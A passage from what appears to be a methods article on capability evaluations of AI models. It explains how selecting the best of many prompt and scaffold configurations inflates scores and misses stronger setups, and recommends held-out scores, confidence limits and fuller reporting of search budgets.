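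The inflation and the shortfall have different causes, so there is no reason for them to be the same size. More runs per configuration reduce the inflation but don't show how a scaffold that nobody built would have scored. Testing more configurations with the same number of runs each can reduce the shortfall, but it usually increases the inflation. The evaluator can estimate the inflation from the data, but the shortfall depends mostly on configurations outside the search.

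Correcting only the inflation can therefore move the reported score further from the best a misuser could achieve. In the first case, a held-out test would lower the expected score from 50% to 40% and increase the shortfall from 5 points to 15. The correction is still right, because 40% is the true rate of the configuration tested, but it would be a mistake to present that figure as the limit of what the model can do. Keeping the inflated score as a safety margin would not help either, because the amount of inflation is unrelated to what the search missed.

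An incomplete search doesn't weaken a claim that a capability is present, because one verified success is enough. Score inflation matters if the claim includes a success rate, because a configuration with a true rate of 40% could be reported at 50%.

The main risk in claiming that a capability is absent is that the search missed a configuration that would have revealed it. Correcting for selection cannot extend the claim to configurations that were not tested.

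A claim that a model is below a threshold can be wrong because of sampling error or because the search missed a better configuration. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the chosen configuration passes 40 of 100 held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 49%, so that configuration is probably below the threshold. This leaves a margin of about 1 point for better configurations the search missed, which is far too small if a new scaffold could add 8 points. If the configuration had passed 8 of 20 tasks instead, the upper limit would be 61%, and the result would not show that even the tested configuration is below the threshold.

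### What to report

Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list of candidates before seeing benchmark results. Hu and Tang recommend publishing a held-out score and its standard error beside the score used for selection. A report on a capability evaluation could include the items below. The example entries are for an evaluator who divides 400 tasks into 200 for searching, 100 for monitoring progress and 100 for the final test.

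| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Options tried | 64 configurations, drawn at random from 640 combinations of prompts, scaffolds, tools and token budgets; no fine-tuning |
| Budget | 3,840 search runs, about 500 monitoring runs and 100 final runs; 100 expert hours |
| Selection rule | Highest pass rate after 60 runs on the search tasks |
| Score in the search | 50% |
| Held-out score | 40 of 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of 30% to 50% |
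| Progress at the end | Monitoring score rose from 36% to 41% over the second half of the search |

The count of options should include abandoned prompts, informal trials and every candidate an automated optimizer tested. The reported budget should also include the token limit per run and whether scores were still rising at that limit.

A plot of the best score so far is a poor way to check whether a search is finding better configurations, because luck alone makes the curve rise. If every configuration has a true score of 30% and is run 60 times, the best observed score rises from about 40% after 16 configurations to about 44% after 64.

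A better curve plots each new leader's score on the monitoring tasks. If the search tests 64 equally promising configurations in random order, the leader will change only about four times. Testing all five leaders, including the first, on 100 monitoring tasks takes about 500 runs. The evaluator should not use these scores to choose the winner or draw strong conclusions from small changes. If two leaders have different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, so the example's 5-point rise could be chance.

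A clear rise in the curve is evidence that more searching would find a better configuration. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because returns diminish whenever an evaluator keeps trying the same kinds of options. For example, the curve could be flat after 64 prompts and still jump when the evaluator tries the first new scaffold.
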